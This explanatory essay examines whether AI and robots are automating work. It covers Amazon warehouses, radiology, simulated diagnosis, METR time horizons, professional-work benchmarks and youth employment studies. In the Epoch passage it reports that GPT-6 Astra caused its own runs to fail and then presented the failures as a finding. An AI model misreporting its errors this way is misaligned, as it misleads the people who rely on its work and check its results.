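The plan was to hire fewer people than growth would otherwise require, rather than dismiss current employees. Some headlines blurred this distinction with the claim that robots would "replace" half a million jobs. Amazon replied that the documents came from one team and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, which leaves open whether the team's forecast was right. An Amazon interviewee told Fortune (2025) that even a highly automated warehouse could employ a thousand people or more, because more robots mean more orders and more errors for people to fix. The company's advanced warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, has about 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees.

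Amazon's unit sales were already growing much faster than its workforce when the report appeared. In the third quarter of 2025, customers bought 11% more items than a year earlier, while the number of employees rose 1.7%, to 1.578 million (EcommerceBytes). Items sold per employee rose by about 9%. That rise is not all due to robots, because independent sellers, who accounted for 62% of the items, ship some of them themselves, and Amazon also uses contractors who are not in its headcount.

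Amazon's headcount was almost unchanged by the end of 2025. The job cuts it announced that autumn affected about 4% of its corporate staff, according to Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*, so they are not evidence of how robots affected warehouse jobs.

Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States in 2026, up from 250,000 the year before, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (Bishop, 2026) notes that other retailers were cutting back. This shows that Amazon still needs many people at its busiest time, but it does not contradict the plan, because a robot bought for the holiday rush would stand idle for much of the year, whereas seasonal workers leave in January. Nobody outside the company can tell how many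 people it would have hired without robots.

The work itself has changed more visibly. At a large Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift trailers, and employees do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of Business Insider's visit. Fortune reports that jobs repairing and managing the robots pay better than the average warehouse role.

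Robots have made picking and packing easier in some ways and harder in others for the people who still do it. A 2025 study in the journal ILR Review found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind caused by repetitive movement. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report, also describes a union group's analysis of data from 2017 to 2020 that found higher injury rates where there were robots. Both findings can be true if most injuries are minor. Amazon reports a 43% fall in recordable injury rates over six years, but that figure does not separate warehouses with robots from those without. In online posts, workers described robotic warehouses as easier on the body but more mentally draining, because the pace was faster and they repeated the same few movements all day.

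## Whether skilled work is being automated in the same way, 2016 to 2026

People can learn to key data, sort mail or pack boxes in weeks. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, train for about five years after medical school, yet much of their work is also image recognition. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

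### Radiology after ten years

Neural networks did learn to read many kinds of scan. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most do one narrow task, such as measuring a tumour or moving a brain scan with a possible bleed to the top of the queue. Very few report on a scan without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is one of them. It won European approval in 2022 to sign off chest X-rays that it scores as almost certainly normal. Like the banks' cheque readers, it passes everything else to a person.

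The MASAI trial in Sweden, with more than 100,000 women, shows how much labour such software can save in the right setting. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read only those that scored 10, while one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. The same saving is not available in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

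Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) followed staff radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software did all the reading, hospitals would still need just as many radiologists if demand for their work rose by 56%, since $1/(1-0.36) \approx 1.56$.

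Employment of radiologists has gone up. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a heavy user of AI, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress the same year, put the average US radiologist's income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. After inflation, the rise in income is roughly 9%. Radiology training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told the Times that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

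### Diagnosing a simulated patient

General models have since taken on more of a doctor's work than reading scans. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians could use reference materials, which a 2025 version of the experiment had not allowed. Critics had called that restriction unfair.

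A simulated case leaves out much of real medical practice. In the 2025 version, a language model had the patient's record, gave each finding when asked, and made up plausible results for tests the original article did not mention. Real patients forget things, or say they take their pills when they don't, and a doctor has to notice that someone is short of breath before asking about it. A case in a medical journal always has a diagnosis, usually a rare one. Many people who visit a clinic have nothing serious, and a system that looked for rare diseases in all of them would order many needless tests. Nobody in the simulation has to treat the patient or take responsibility for mistakes.

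These omissions are good reasons not to expect the same scores in a hospital, but they don't explain the 47-percentage-point gap between the system and physicians who faced the same simulated cases. Working out a diagnosis from a set of findings is a large part of what makes medicine skilled, and software now does it better than generalists.

### Why a skilled job may be harder to automate than its parts

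People who think skilled work is fundamentally different usually start with its goals. A researcher planning an experiment must first decide what would count as a useful result, whereas a keyer can tell when an address is finished.

Rare cases are a further obstacle. A factory needs about 300 examples to test its inspection system. Collecting that many examples of a disease that appears in one scan in 100,000 would take 30 million scans.

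Someone also has to be responsible for the result. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications from an online directory by the kind of work they do. More than half create information, such as text or images. None was mainly for authorising or assigning work, which the paper attributes partly to concerns about accountability. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the directory shows what developers sell and the study classified each product by its main use. For example, a general agent that also approved expenses would not count under "authorise".

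The most precise version of the case concerns how tasks depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer set it out in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a job has ten steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

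| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's time. In its model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

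In a hypothetical job, a worker has 12 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so a worker who divides the time equally produces $3^4 = 81$ units. A machine could do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, below the worker's 3.

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
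| 0 | 3 | 81 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 × 4³ = 128 |
| 2 | 6 | 2² × 6² = 144 |
| 3 | 12 | 2³ × 12 = 96 |
| 4 | none | 2⁴ = 16 |

The firm does best by automating two tasks, even if the machine is worse than the worker at both. Automating a third reduces output. Partial automation also makes the worker's hours more valuable, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that it can raise labour income. They conclude that indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this.

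The example exaggerates the gain from freeing a worker's time, because a radiologist who spends six hours on a scan will not read it twice as well as in three. The less the extra time helps, the smaller the gain. The gain also doesn't protect skilled workers permanently. The machine should take all four tasks once its quality passes 12, the most the worker could reach by spending the whole day on one task. Gans and Goldfarb add that firms may automate several tasks together even if the machines improve gradually. For example, a firm that must pay a full salary while any task is left saves that salary only when it automates the last one.

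### Agents that do the whole sequence

The counterargument is that address readers and cheque readers are a poor guide to general models. Each did one step, and people or other software had to connect it to the next. An AI agent is a general model that can use software tools in sequence. It can open files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so it also connects the steps.

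This weakens the O-ring argument in two ways. First, a mistake at one step no longer has to ruin the result, because the agent may find and repair it. If it repaired half of its mistakes, the ten-step job would succeed 78% of the time instead of 60%. Second, a new model tends to be better at many steps at once, whereas the Postal Service had to pay for a better address reader that improved only one step. Small improvements across all the steps can greatly improve the chance of finishing a long job. In the first table, raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 99% takes a 50-step job from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

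Some evidence suggests that the improvement is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 judgements of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's occupational database. Performance mostly rose gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups. The study covers only tasks that language models can attempt in text, so it excludes work such as examining a patient.

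#### Measuring work in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a sequence agents can manage. It collects tasks, largely in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. It does not measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

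The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) and other news reports described this as a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass a 160-hour working month in about nine months.

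Progress has surprised people who follow it closely. In January, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The forecast turned out to be quite close to the 27 hours measured in November, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

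The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. Few people have completed the longest tasks, so METR often estimates how long they take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

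Doublings are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so this is mostly a reason to discount the early part of the chart, and recent progress looks, if anything, more impressive.

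### What success half the time is worth

The cheque reader of the 1990s also handled only half of its cases, but it identified which ones it could read reliably. An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks usually returns a result whether or not it has succeeded, so a person has to work out which results are good.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of checking. Let $H$ be what a person charges for the task, $p$ the agent's chance of success, $a$ the price of running it and $v$ the cost of checking what it produces. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, the firm saves money when

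$$a + v < pH$$

In an invented example, an expert earns $60 an hour, so a 27-hour task costs $1,620, and running the agent costs $100.

| | Agent succeeds 50% of the time | Agent succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 4 hours | $1,150 | $664 |
| Checking takes 15 hours | $1,810 | $1,324 |

If checking takes four hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves the firm 29%, but if it takes 15 hours, the firm would do better without the agent. When automatic tests can do the checking, as they can for some software, even a fairly unreliable agent is worth using, because the firm can run it again whenever it fails. There is no such test for a legal opinion, and a lawyer may have to repeat most of the research to check it.

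A firm that wanted to skip checking would need a success rate far higher than 50%. For firms deciding what to delegate without review, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends METR's 80% horizon, though one result in five would still be bad. That horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon and is always much shorter.

#### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives results from its own researchers' everyday use of agents. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

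Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, though the latter is well outside the range of the data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI and one of nine minutes for Google, and finds that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than the real one for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

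Those multiples are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index. Researchers also delegate tasks that nobody has done before, some of which may be impossible, and benchmarks leave such tasks out. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by measurement alone. The agents do worse at everyday research, which is messier than a benchmark.

The agents are useful anyway. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. OpenAI sells the agents and does not pay list prices, so neither figure shows what another firm would pay. But agents that succeed half the time are useful when people can check the results quickly, as these researchers can with code.

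METR found a similar divide when it added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR added only a few such tasks, and scores on them are rising. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

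### Tests on paid professional work

Other researchers test agents on work that somebody has paid for. Their results look contradictory.

| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which an expert finds the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own office tasks | Requirements that the AI's work met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
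| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects judged as good as a professional's, or better | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The model receives the necessary files and a clear request, and most tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, so its score of 83% is probably lower than the best models would get now.

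The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, has harder tasks. It consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree surgeon. The agent has to deliver the finished work using professional design or video software.

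The best score was 2.5% when the test came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three are older than the models that lead other rankings at the end of 2026. The score has risen quickly, but the agents were not yet a bargain. If Fable 5 spent its full budget of up to $150 on every project, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not counting the cost of having someone review the work and reject the other five or so. The average project in the test cost a client less than $600.

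Sorting good results from bad is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge tuned to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the correct figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture of it made with an image generator. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software to catch this, a skill the agents themselves lack.

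In the same test, agents were no worse at projects that had taken people longer, which casts doubt on hours as a general measure of difficulty. Agents could finish some long jobs in digital art or programming within minutes but failed at some quick ones, such as transcribing music. So a 27-hour horizon in software does not mean that agents can do 27-hour tasks in every office job.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The best model met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, yet staff would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. This is an example of the O-ring problem. If a report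 must meet ten independent requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, about one report in 75 will meet them all.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not pass either, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). But Epoch removes a task from the test once a model can do it, as it did with making basic charts, which Epoch now partly automates. Because only the tasks that models can't yet do remain, models will always fall short on the test, even as the list of tasks gets shorter.

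Higher benchmark scores would not fully settle whether skilled work is being automated in the same way. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The tasks begin after someone has talked to the client and written the brief. Average scores also hide a lot of variation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering.

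### Employment since 2022

If agents were replacing skilled workers on a large scale, employment figures should show it. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years. Three studies from 2026 looked for an effect on employment, mainly among young people, and their findings conflict.

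In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first study, in 2025, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. It compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm could not explain the difference. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen.

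A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these jobs have disappeared. If employment fell by 11% in exposed jobs and rose by 10% elsewhere, the gap would be 19%. The payroll data also can't rule out other causes that affected the same jobs. Technology companies hired too many programmers in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, and programming is among the most exposed occupations.

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The two findings are compatible. If a firm's yearly hires equal 10% of its staff and it hires a tenth fewer, its headcount is only 1% lower after a year, which is hard to distinguish from other changes.

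Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market was the cause. A researcher who looked only at exposed jobs would have blamed AI for the whole decline, so the comparison is a useful check on the other two studies. AI could still have affected hiring in a few occupations by too little to show in the total.

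All three studies depend on exposure scores, which Gans and Goldfarb criticise. A radiologist's job includes a lot of work that AI can do, but hospitals keep hiring radiologists.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Lower hiring of beginners fits both accounts. Firms often give beginners the well-defined parts of a project and have a senior colleague check the work. Agents can now do many of those parts, whether or not they will ever do the rest. The accounts differ on what happens to experienced workers. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, the pay of experienced workers in exposed jobs should hold steady or rise, as it did for Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks. If agents are taking over whole jobs, experienced workers' employment and pay should start to fall a few years after beginners' employment does. A shortage of trained beginners could also raise senior pay for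 a while, so pay alone would not show which account is right.

A difference would appear sooner in the time people spend checking. If an agent is right more often but a lawyer still needs all day to verify its work, the lawyer stays employed. OpenAI and Google already publish how often their agents succeed on real assignments, but few firms publish how many hours their staff spend reviewing and repairing the results, or what share of them staff accept unread.

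It would also help to know whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their programming. METR has measured this twice, a year apart, on a handful of tasks, which is too little data to estimate a doubling time. If models go from borderline to routinely useful at designing METR's own tests while the length of the software tasks they can complete keeps doubling, unclear goals will have been a temporary obstacle.

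Responsibility is the easiest of the four obstacles to observe, because contracts and regulations set out who is liable. A hospital that lets software sign off normal chest X-rays needs a regulator to permit it and an insurer to cover missed findings. ChestLink has had European approval for this use since 2022. Radiologists' jobs would look much less secure if hospitals also widely used such software for abnormal scans and the supplier accepted liability for the reports.
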